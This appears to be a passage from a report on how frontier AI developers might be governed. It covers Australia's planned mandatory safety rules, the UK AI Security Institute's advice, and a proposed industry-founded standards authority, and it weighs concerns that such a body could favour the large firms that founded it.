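Australia may soon provide a comparison with mandatory rules. In November its government announced that it would require developers of the most advanced models to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, with "significant penalties" for those that don't. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government hasn't said when the rules will begin or which models they will cover. Several of the proposed duties resemble what developers have already promised elsewhere. If developers keep those promises before the Australian penalties begin, the penalties can't be the reason, but if they act only afterwards, the promises probably had little effect.

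### Advice from the UK institute

On October 12, the UK AI Security Institute published its view of technical best practice for developing advanced AI. The institute is a research body within the British government and cannot fine developers that ignore its advice. Developers might follow the advice because they trust the institute's researchers, who have tested many leading models, or because they expect other developers to follow it.

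It is too early to tell whether trust in the institute or coordination matters more, or whether developers will follow the institute's advice at all. Trust should have the greatest effect on practices that outsiders can't see, such as how a developer monitors AI agents working on its own code. Coordination should have more effect on matters that involve other companies, such as a common format for reporting incidents. Researchers could compare how quickly developers adopt the two kinds of advice. A developer that cites the institute in its safety policy may already have been doing what the institute advises.

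The institute also has many competitors. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes "a cacophony rather than solutions", with the EU, the G7, the United Nations and the US government all working on their own standards or tests. Each new set of advice makes the others less of a focal point. This matters less if the advice overlaps, because a developer can follow several sets at once, as with the EU's and California's computation thresholds. But when two governments want the same test run in different ways, a developer has to choose one or pay for both.

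### A standards authority founded by the developers

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a single body to set standards for the most advanced AI models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices American brokers under government oversight. TechCentral reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

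OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. It doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

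*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail of The Information's report. According to the article, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier safety promises, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

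Such a body could settle many questions simply by choosing a standard, because the three founders' policies already resemble one another and each founder could probably accept either of the others' definitions. Hassabis thinks developers will want to take part because being tested would be prestigious. Once the founders report incidents in the same form and use the same certified auditors, customers and insurers may start to expect this of every developer. The White House seems to have hoped for something similar, since 李 reports that it told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

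But the companies that choose the standard can also choose one that suits them. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The authority would still decide which models need assessment, so its standards could later apply to companies that had no part in writing them. 李 reports that people in the industry worry this would create a barrier to entry. For example, OpenAI could easily follow a rule to withdraw a dangerous model that runs on its own servers, but a developer could not withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

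Even a rule that looks neutral can favour large companies. An audit that costs $10 million would take 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but 10% if it is $100 million. Hassabis's proposal would reduce this problem by exempting start-ups and academic systems and giving independent experts a majority on the board. It isn't clear whether the three companies' authority will have the same protections.

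Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover". He thinks comparable international bodies in finance worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. His objection is strongest for rules that would cost the founding companies money. They have good reasons to agree on a reporting form, but each would be tempted to break a rule that required it to delay a profitable model.

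Influence can also come from people moving between policy work, AI companies and government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write Carnegie's guide to SB 53 before he joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball advised on it before he joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the guide's writers, now works for the California emergency office that receives incident reports under the law. Few people have the right knowledge, and such moves don't show that anybody shaped the advice to suit a future employer, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge how independent the advice is.

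The expectations view and the worry about capture are compatible, because firms can have good reason to follow a standard that favours the companies that wrote it. The important question for the public is whether the founders would choose a safer protocol that cost them more. It would be evidence against capture if the authority adopted rules that its founders dislike and independent researchers recommend, or assessments that open models can pass when they are equally safe. Rules that closely follow the founders' existing practices would be harder to interpret, because those practices might be the best available or merely the cheapest for the founders. Researchers could tell more easily if the authority published the alternatives it rejected and its reasons.
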